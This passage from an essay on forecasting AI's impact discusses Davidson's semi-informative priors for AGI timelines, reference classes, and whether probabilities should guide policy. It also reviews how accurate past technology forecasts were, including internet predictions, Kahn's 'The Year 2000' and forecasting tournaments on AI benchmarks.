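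Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a much lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year is 1 in N, then after 70 years of failure the chance of success within 14 more is:

14 / (N + 83)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's 14/85. Other values give much lower answers.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2040 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 16% |
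| 1 in 50 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 300 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

To choose N, Davidson looked at several kinds of comparable case, which is why he calls the resulting priors "semi-informative". He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. That suggested a starting chance between 1 in 300 and 1 in 50, with the lower figure allowing for his having picked successes. He also looked at famous mathematical conjectures, which have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any given year. The conjectures gave him his best data, but he thought they were the least relevant to AGI. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate, and called all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak.

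He then repeated the calculation, changing what counted as a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted 1% increases in total research, and 15% when he counted 1% increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The last two were higher because research and computing were growing unusually fast. He combined these estimates, allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and got 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

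The calculation also shows that 70 years of failure should lower the estimated chance of AGI only slightly. Someone who starts at 1 in 300 a year ends up at 1 in 370. Davidson points out that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must be relying mostly on an initial assumption that it would take hundreds or thousands of years. The fact that researchers have been promising AGI for decades is therefore little reason to expect it to take decades more.

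A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an illustrated guide to the method, called it "useless", doubting that a "first trial" means anything for AGI or could be given a sensible probability. The commenter has a point, because nobody in 1956 was running a trial that could have produced AGI that year. Davidson accepts that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic. He compared his method with one in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and found that after a few decades the two gave annual chances within a factor of two of each other. This answers part of the objection, but he tested only a few such alternatives, and the starting chance is still a matter of judgment.

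Davidson also deliberately ignored the evidence on how capable AI systems are, so his 20% is only a prior. LEAP's median expert, who could take AI's progress into account, gave an 80% chance of AGI by 2100. Moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is 16 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2100 as if it won't. The comparison is loose because Davidson's definition of AGI is stricter, but it suggests that experts' views of AI's progress matter far more than the prior's exact value.

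### The reference class problem

Davidson's choice of comparable cases illustrates a general difficulty. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the choice of similar drivers makes only a modest difference. Rarer events leave much more room for choice. Tetlock has observed that in 2015 a forecaster could have treated a Greek exit from the euro as a failed negotiation, a country leaving an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

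AI fits into at least three classes. The table gives a base rate for each, but only to show how much the rate depends on the class chosen. The counts in the first two rows are invented, and the third treats the rise of farming and the Industrial Revolution as the only changes of their size.

| AI as | Record | Base rate for outranking the internet |
|---|---|---|
| A software product | 1 in 100,000 products | 0.001% |
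| A general-purpose technology | 5 of 25 technologies | 20% |
| A change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | 2 in about 10,000 years | 0.3% in any 14-year period |

The first two rates differ by a factor of 20,000, though AI clearly belongs to both classes. The third measures something slightly different. Every change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution outranks the internet by definition, so the record can show only how often such changes begin, and even that depends on how one counts. Davidson also assumed two such events, but he counted technological progress instead of years, because far more progress happens in a modern year than in an ancient one. This gave him a ceiling of about 1 in 130 a year, or roughly 10% over 14 years.

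Some reference classes are still better than others. Narayanan and Kapoor say a base rate is reliable to the extent that the new event and the old ones result from similar processes. By that standard, software products are a poor comparison for AI. Most matter little because they do one job for a limited group of customers, while people already use AI for writing, programming, research and much else.

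General-purpose technologies are a better comparison, but historians usually recognise one only after it has changed the economy. A list of them therefore leaves out technologies that looked equally promising and then disappointed, so a base rate taken from it will be too high for a technology whose effects are not yet known. A fair comparison class would include every technology that informed people once expected to transform the economy, but it would be much harder to compile.

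For more extreme outcomes, people who disagree can choose reference classes that give opposite answers. The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. Humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, so the base rate for an invention killing everyone is about 0%. But about a dozen times, he says, one human-like species has given rise to a more intelligent one that then wiped it out, so the base rate for that is about 100%. People on the forum LessWrong call this exchange "reference class tennis". The biology is disputable, but his point is that each side has to justify its choice of class with something other than the base rate.

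### Inside and outside views

Forecasters take an outside view when they reason from comparable cases, and an inside view when they start from the details of the case at hand. *AI 2027* takes mostly an inside view, because its forecast depends on how AI companies might use their own systems to speed up research. Davidson's forecast takes an outside view, because it depends little on observations of actual AI systems.

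The case for the outside view is that details distract forecasters. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared the predictions of experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used less information. Meehl thought this was partly because the psychologists became absorbed in each patient's story and forgot how common each outcome was. A detailed scenario about AI can have the same effect on its readers.

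The case for the inside view is that past cases can mislead when something important has changed. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal considers estimating AI's danger from the number of deaths it has caused so far. This would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people who worry about extinction are worried about later ones. Forecasts of AI's economic effects based on its record so far have the same weakness, whether they predict large effects or small ones.

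This difference helps explain why so few people changed their minds in the 2023 debate about AI risk. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) quotes a finding from the debate that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several logical steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments were useful.

Uncertainty too deep to express as a probability, called "Knightian" after the economist Frank Knight, also affects how people talk to each other about AI. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observes that people worried about AI often make claims that others consider impossible to justify by any method they currently have. He advises making claims that listeners can engage with however much Knightian uncertainty they see.

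In practice, neither view works alone. Putting AI in the same class as electricity requires deciding which details of AI matter. Someone who imagines AI speeding up its own development still has to estimate how likely each step is, and usually does so by thinking of similar cases. Giving answers from several reference classes, as Davidson did, at least shows how much the answer depends on the class chosen.

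### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on anyone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or their own track record. Astronomers, for example, can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining records of thousands of small impacts with physics. AI has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so forecasters are left with personal judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

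A good record doesn't help much either, because ordinary scoring can't detect exaggerated forecasts of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. This forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. But such events rarely come up, and the penalty for saying 1% when nothing happens is tiny. It would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure of telling the two apart with one common scoring rule, and around a trillion with another.

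This argument is strong for extinction but applies less well to most of the Richter scale. The experts in LEAP gave level 9 a 24% chance, and scoring can easily identify a forecaster who regularly gives a 24% chance to events that almost never happen. Forecasts about level 9 do share two of the other problems, because people disagree about the reference class and will wait many years to learn the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think forecasts of AI's performance and economic effects have a role in policy, provided the outcomes are well defined.

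Alexander defends probabilities for unique events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that someone who has studied whether people will reach Mars by 2050 needs some way to report a conclusion, and "5%" is clearer than "very unlikely". He denies that giving a number means claiming to know a lot. A coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads, because the number describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence. He agrees that people should hold probabilities about AI more loosely than most other probabilities, but still thinks a probability is the best way to state a loosely held view.

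Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him in principle. They object to governments using such numbers to restrict what people may do, for example by banning the open release of AI models, when nobody can explain the numbers to the people affected. A forecaster's estimate of 10% can therefore be reasonable without justifying legislation in the way that a measured 10% risk would.

Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answers them more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She points out that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but a vaguer one. Her example of what numbers can add is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave an invasion by the end of 2022 a 34% chance. By 11 February they had raised it to 70%, two days after Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not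 Invade Ukraine". Russia invaded on 24 February. This shows that numbers can be useful without a large set of similar cases. But the forecasters could follow the news from week to week and had their answer within three months, so the example is little evidence of how useful forecasts for 2100 are.

A better reason to use numbers is that they make contradictions easier to see. Hickman imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which they think has a 1% chance of happening. These numbers can't all be right, because 1% of one in a thousand is one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's stated total risk. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the person had said only "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried".

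### Ranges of probability

People who want the clarity of numbers without false precision can give a range, known as an imprecise probability. They might put the chance of AI outranking the internet at between 10% and 60%, meaning that the evidence doesn't favour any figure within that range. This can be enough to make a decision. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance is above 5%, the whole range supports it. If it is worth taking only above 40%, the range leaves the question open, whereas a single estimate of 35% would suggest rejecting the precaution and hide that uncertainty.

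Lohn recommends a related method that separates evidence for an outcome from the absence of evidence against it. For example, you might have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. A single estimate might be 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star. Unlike that estimate, the gap between 1/6 and 4/6 shows how much you don't know.

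Applied to AI, the method divides a person's view into evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The single probability leaves out the ignorance and is the evidence for a catastrophe as a share of all the evidence for and against. Lohn shows that the two sides of the 2023 debate could have given very different probabilities while agreeing exactly on the evidence for catastrophe.

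| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this example, the two sides would make more progress by discussing the sceptics' reasons for reassurance than by revisiting the case for catastrophe. But the numbers are only one possibility, because no one asked the participants these questions. Lohn thinks their written arguments suggest that they did disagree about the evidence for catastrophe.

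The method has a serious weakness when analysts combine several people's views, because the result depends heavily on the assumptions and the rule they use. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, the combined Belief is 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Lohn concedes that these differences are an important shortcoming, and that putting numbers on evidence for an unprecedented event is as hard as putting a probability on the event itself. The method is most useful for making experts say how much of their estimate comes from evidence and how much from not knowing.

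### Confident denial

People often treat a lack of data as a reason to expect nothing dramatic. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in 2023 that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and nobody can foresee what AI will do. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that society should go ahead with AI. Alexander replied that having no idea what will happen is not a reason to think it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, he argued, no base rate would apply, and nobody would find that reassuring. Killing everyone might be only one of 100 things the aliens could want, but that wouldn't make its probability 1%.

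Someone who thinks AI's future is unknowable can't also be 99% sure that it will matter no more than the internet, or 99% sure that it will matter far more.

Alexander recommends a probability of 50% for a statement about which one knows nothing. This doesn't mean every claim about AI should start at 50%, because the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as it does with Laplace's rule. A completely ignorant person would say 50% if asked whether AI will rank above the internet. If asked whether it will rank above, below or level with the internet, the same person would give each answer a probability of one third.

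Specific claims can fail in more ways than vague ones, so they should start with lower probabilities. "AI will push growth above 10% a year by 2035" requires several things to happen by a certain date and is false if any of them doesn't. A sceptic can reasonably begin at a few per cent without any data, but needs evidence or a strong argument to go from there to one in 10,000. For comparison, Davidson's most pessimistic inputs still gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2036.

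Narayanan and Kapoor say the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for governments, but it doesn't make catastrophe any less likely. They also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the view that nobody can forecast such risks.

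A forecast that AI will reach level 8 needs evidence too, even though it can look cautious because it lies between the extremes. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will match the internet and go no further leaves only a 10% chance for a disappointment or a much larger change, and the missing data makes it hard to rule out either.

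## Forecasts about the internet and other earlier technologies

Early forecasters of the internet had little more data than AI forecasters have now, and enough time has passed to check their predictions. Elon University has collected more than 4,200 statements about the future of computer networks made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. A technology's capabilities affect how it spreads, which in turn shapes its effects, and some of the best-known forecasters of the 1990s were right about one of these stages but badly wrong about another.

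### Stoll, Metcalfe and Krugman

In February 1995, Newsweek published a column by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who had been online for two decades, headlined "The Internet? Bah!" It has become a standard example of a failed forecast, but people often misreport it. According to TheWrap, Stoll argued that the internet was never going to catch on. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* says he predicted that the internet would die after 1996, and it attributes to him a sentence about hardware reaching its limit in the mid-1990s. That sentence doesn't appear in the column, which The Hustle reprints in full.

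Stoll assumed the network would survive and attacked promises about what it would replace. In the passage preserved by Elon University, he denied that online databases would replace daily newspapers, that CD-ROMs could replace good teachers, or that networks would change how government works. He was badly wrong about newspapers and mostly right about teachers. On shopping, he pointed out that his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the internet did in a month, and that there was no trustworthy way to send money online. Both were fair descriptions of 1995, but he treated them as if they would last. He thought the deeper obstacle was the lack of salespeople, because anyone buying a Toyota or 5,000 CD-ROM drives would want to talk to a person.

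Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers within a building. In December 1995 he wrongly predicted in the magazine InfoWorld that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996. His reasons, which Elon University also records, were mostly technical and financial. The network was sometimes overloaded and coped badly, and he thought the flat rate customers paid could never finance the extra capacity. The 1995 Blog (2015) also lists security breaches among his reasons.

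Metcalfe repeated the forecast in a column three months later, this time citing market analysts who expected a "hangover". Khare (1996) reproduced the column in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*. When the collapse didn't come, Metcalfe blended a copy of his original column and swallowed it in front of an audience. He understood networks better than almost anyone, and the problems he named were real, but he underestimated how hard engineers and investors would work to solve them once so many people wanted to be online.

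The economist Paul Krugman made the forecast that bears most directly on AI. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong* (1998), he began with Metcalfe's law, which holds that the number of possible connections in a network grows with the square of its membership. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and 20 can form 190. He objected that most people have nothing to say to each other, and predicted that the internet's growth would therefore soon slow drastically. By 2005, he wrote, it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

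The first half of this forecast, about diffusion, was wrong. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* defends the second half, about effects. In his own article, Krugman also expected productivity growth to drop sharply in 1998 and inflation to return, but Econlib (2010) reports that productivity growth held up and inflation stayed below 4%. Econlib (2014) quotes his later admission that he had been wrong to doubt a productivity boom.

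### The optimists

Stoll's column also describes what internet enthusiasts were predicting. Nicholas Negroponte, who directed the MIT Media Lab, correctly predicted that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet, to which Stoll answered "Uh, sure." Other enthusiasts expected shops to become obsolete and governments to become more democratic, and those forecasts have been much less accurate.

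Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, looked forward in 1995 to the day his daughter would find a roll-up colour screen in her cereal packet, according to the New Statesman (2016). People also expected the internet to bring world peace, as they had earlier expected of the telegraph, telephone, radio and television, Elon University notes. Literal's *Imagining the Internet*, a summary of a book about these forecasts, also lists predictions of a paperless society and of human extinction after a takeover by intelligent machines.

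| Forecaster | Capability | Diffusion | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoll | Reading on a screen is a chore (true in 1995) | Little shopping online (wrong) | Newspapers and teachers keep their place (half right) |
| Metcalfe | The network fails in 1996 (wrong) | Company websites get no visitors (wrong) | – |
| Krugman | Progress in computing slows (wrong) | Growth slows drastically (wrong) | No bigger than the fax machine (disputed) |
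| Optimists | Screens cheap enough to give away (wrong so far) | Books and news sold online (right) | World peace, no more shops (wrong) |

The sceptics' worst forecasts were about how the internet would spread, while the optimists' were about its effects. *A brief history of the future of manufacturing* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2007) found that professional forecasters also greatly underestimated how fast American manufacturers would adopt the internet in the 1990s, although the same review includes factory technologies of the 1980s that disappointed.

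### How much the internet turned out to matter

Judging Krugman's forecast requires knowing how large the internet's effect was, and experts disagreed about that even after the internet had arrived. In May 2000 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the market value of Cisco, which made network equipment, probably exceeded that of the world's whole fax industry. The economist Robin Hanson replied in an email, *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K* (2000), that he had winced at Krugman's line too but read it as hyperbole. Share prices were a poor way to settle the question, because Cisco's fell by more than 80% over the next two and a half years.

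Economists had been having a similar argument about computers since the 1980s. In 1987 Robert Solow, who won the Nobel prize for his work on growth, wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had spent heavily on computers, yet output per hour had been growing about half as fast as it did in the decades before 1973.

In a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the Stanford economic historian Paul David offered an explanation based on the slow spread of electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first New York power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until about 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged only in the following decade.

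The delay came from the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, switch off idle machines and put up lighter single-storey buildings. These changes usually meant building a new factory, and few owners would scrap an old one that still made money.

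David suggested that computers might be following the same path, and American productivity growth did speed up around 1995. But his argument can't show in advance which technologies will raise productivity after a long delay. Ten years after an invention, productivity figures would be weak whether the technology was going to matter as much as electricity or never matter much, so weak figures have a likelihood ratio close to one.

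Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, thinks the productivity gains from computers and the internet have already come and were small. In an article in 2000 and a book in 2016, he argued that these technologies were much less important than electricity, the internal combustion engine and indoor plumbing. By his estimates, American total factor productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1920 and 1970, about 1% a year in the internet decade from 1994 to 2004, and 0.4% a year in the ten years after that.

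Gordon also asks audiences to choose between two packages. One has running water, indoor toilets and all the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon. The other adds everything invented since, including smartphones and Facebook, but has no running water or indoor toilets. Hardly anyone chooses the second. Because both packages include the web, the choice compares plumbing with only the internet's development since 2002.

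Gordon's critics reply that the statistics miss much of the internet's value to people because so much of it is free. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various services for a year. The median answers were about $17,500 for search engines and $8,400 for email, although users pay almost nothing for either. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have also argued that official figures understate productivity while firms are still reorganising around a new technology. The figures count the hours spent on new software and training as a cost but omit the know-how those hours create.

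Both replies have merit, but counting unmeasured benefits doesn't clearly favour the internet over earlier inventions. Few people would give up clean water or electric light for anything near what they pay for them, so those inventions also did more good than the statistics show. Syverson doubts that free services explain the slowdown after 2004. He calculated that by 2015 the slowdown had cost the US roughly $3 trillion in yearly output, more than most estimates of what the unmeasured benefits could be worth.

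This dispute matters for AI because many forecasts measure AI's effect against the internet's. Silver puts the internet and electricity on the same level of his scale, which in effect disagrees with Gordon. If Gordon is right and the internet belongs a level lower, then "as big as the internet" describes an effect only a tenth the size of electricity's. Two people who use the phrase and agree on every detail of what AI will do can therefore still appear to disagree tenfold about the size of its effect.

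### Rutherford, Szilard and lists of mistakes

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, famously told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good evidence. Physicists could release energy by firing particles at atoms, but so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it yielded.

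Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in The Times, and it annoyed him. By his own account, he was crossing a street soon afterwards when he saw a way round the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction would set off two more, and the process would keep itself going. He applied for a patent in 1934 but didn't know which element would work. His experiments failed, and by December 1938 he was ready to withdraw the patent. That month, chemists in Berlin split uranium. The first reactor ran in Chicago four years later.

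Rutherford was right about every method anyone had tried, but he was wrong to treat the lack of a known method as a reason to think there was none. Someone who is sure today that AI can't transform the economy may be making the same mistake. But we can't tell from this story how often confident denials are wrong, because correct denials are rarely remembered as great predictions. In 1989, for example, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and many physicists correctly dismissed the claim within weeks.

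Collections of famous mistakes have the same defect, because they would look much the same whether forecasters were usually right or usually wrong. The New Statesman took Berners-Lee's cereal packet from Elon's collection and recommended the collection to readers who wanted to have fun with "weird and wonderful" predictions. If only 5% of its 4,200 statements were ridiculous, a journalist could still find 210 of them, and if another 5% were very accurate, a second journalist could use those to argue that experts had predicted well.

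Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, each side lists the forecasts that suit it. Elon University's collection is much better than such a list, because Janna Anderson and 65 undergraduates searched nearly 500 publications for it. But they were looking for people with something important to say, and they searched in 2003, when the internet's success was already well known, which may have biased their selection.

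### Scoring whole collections of forecasts

A fairer test scores every forecast in a complete set. The most thoroughly examined set comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technologists to rate each forecast from one ("a truly remarkable prediction") to five ("What were they thinking?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of two or better, the threshold for counting as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation.

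Kahn and Wiener had apparently expected to do twice as well. Muehlhauser (2016) explains in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the claims that each innovation on their first list was very likely. They had a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between five to one against and five to one on, which correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%. They must therefore have thought each item on the first list more than 83% likely.

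Albright's judges rated about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication as correct, but no more than half in any other field. Albright thought this was because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume the trend would continue. Krugman had gone through the same list in 1998 and counted only about a third of the items as having happened, which shows how much the score depends on the judge. He also couldn't think of any important new technology since 1967 that Kahn had left out.

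Kahn was badly wrong about the effects of technology. He expected living standards to double in a third of a century, with a 30-hour working week and 13 weeks of holiday a year. Krugman concluded that people overestimate technology, and on the next page underestimated the internet, which belonged to the one field where Kahn had done well. Kay (1998) drew a more careful lesson from the same forecasts in *The future is not what it used to be*. He suggested that electronics was an extraordinary exception that had misled people into exaggerating how fast everything else was changing.

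*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) used a larger and more varied sample. It had about 300 forecasts, according to *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), and counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted date. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) used 81 forecasts for 2020 from publications of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists scored these, giving partial credit to forecasts that were partly right. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared Americans' predictions from a much earlier period with what had happened since.

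| Study | What counted as a success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wise | Fulfilled or on the way to it | Under 50% |
| Albright | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Happened near the predicted date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | Ready, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% (average score) |

The last two studies used very different rules, so the figures of 14% and 76% are not directly comparable. Fye and colleagues allowed an error of 30% of the forecast's length in either direction. Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that a weapon would appear 25 years later, in 2020. Fye and colleagues would accept any date from mid-2012 to mid-2027. If the weapon appeared in 2005, they would count the forecast as a failure, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

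Kott and Perconti also made their test easier by asking only whether a technology was ready, not how many armies had bought it. Forecasts about information technology scored 87% on average, compared with 65% for those about weapons, armour and vehicles. This fits Albright's result and gives some reason to expect forecasts of AI's capabilities to do better than forecasts about technologies such as new sources of energy. But Kott and Perconti didn't count technologies that nobody had predicted, and they admit that such surprises can matter just as much to an army.

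These studies found mixed results for expert forecasts. Wise found that general technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the subject didn't help at all. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Mullins, who had worked on that study, later led a follow-up of 423 forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It found that extrapolating trends worked better than expert opinion, and that forecasts about the economy did worse than those in any other field.

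Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less well than the technology itself. Kahn's forecast of a leisure society and the economic forecasts in Mullins's sample fit this pattern. This suggests that forecasts about AI's place in history deserve less trust than forecasts about what AI will be able to do, even when the same person makes both.

None of these scores means much, though. Muehlhauser reviewed most of the studies and thought he could learn little from them, because forecasters rarely said how confident they were and nobody knows how hard their questions were. Someone who predicts that the world's population will exceed five billion in ten years, for example, will be right but deserves no credit. Forecasters also mark their own work generously. The futurist behind the blog Andy Hinesight scored himself and his colleagues at about 67%, and describes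 rereading Albright's result as a splash of cold water.

### Early predictions of human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala started with 257 predictions about AI itself made since 1950, of which 95 gave some idea of when machines would match human intelligence. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single date, using the middle of any range. More than a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern.

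Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, but they read it as recording whether the forecaster was an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again.

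| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

After the correction, the groups differ considerably. People working specifically on AGI expected it soonest, and outsiders expected it latest. As with Anthropic's staff, either knowledge or self-selection could explain the difference. The tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years remains, though it is much weaker among ordinary AI researchers.

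Armstrong and Sotala thought it was hard to predict when AI would arrive, partly because nobody knew whether it needed more work or new ideas. Managers can often estimate how long a large amount of familiar work will take, but new ideas are much harder to schedule, as Szilard found. Armstrong and Sotala's example was the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. They took its age as a hint that a proof probably wasn't close, and mathematicians rarely guessed at a date.

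The failed predictions also came from a biased sample. Human-level AI didn't exist in 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, while predictions of later dates couldn't yet have failed. People who expected a longer wait were also less likely to announce a date in public. When the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed researchers in the early 1970s, most of them seem to have expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years. Armstrong and Sotala apparently counted the whole survey as one prediction, which gave dozens of cautious researchers the same weight as one enthusiast.

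## Forecasts about AI that have been scored

More recently, forecasters in tournaments and surveys have answered narrower questions about AI, each with a fixed date and an uncertain outcome. The organisers recorded every forecast in advance, so nobody could later pick out only the worst or best ones.

### The 2022 tournament

One of these exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which the Forecasting Research Institute later drew the sceptics for its debate on AI risk. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. They last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects including AI, clean energy and nuclear weapons.

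Three of the AI questions were about the best AI score on a standard test: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). A fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

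| Measure | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress, but the experts gave the actual results about two and a half times as much probability. The same improvement in language models raised all four results, so they are much closer to one surprise than to four. A single likelihood ratio of 2.5 would take someone who began undecided about which group to trust on AI tests to only about 70% in favour of the experts. If the four results were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be about 65 times as high on the experts' figures as on the superforecasters'.

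The climate questions are a further reason for caution. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In both AI and climate technology, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have known more, or may just have been more hopeful about their own field.

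Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Superforecasters and experts did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

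Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median forecasts didn't beat trend extrapolation. Suppose three people forecast 20, 50 and 80 and the answer is 45. Their errors average 22, but the median is off by only 5 because the high and low forecasts offset each other. This helps only when people err in different directions. If nearly everyone forecasts too low, as they did on the AI tests, the median will be too low too.

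The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores give no reason to trust participants who were worried about AI more or less than those who weren't. The comparison could have missed a weak correlation, because 38 questions, only some of them about AI, measure a person's skill imprecisely.

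### Forecasts for 2025

People who follow AI closely did better at forecasting test results one year ahead. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. The starting scores below include OpenAI's o3 model, which appeared while the survey was open. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert.

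| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
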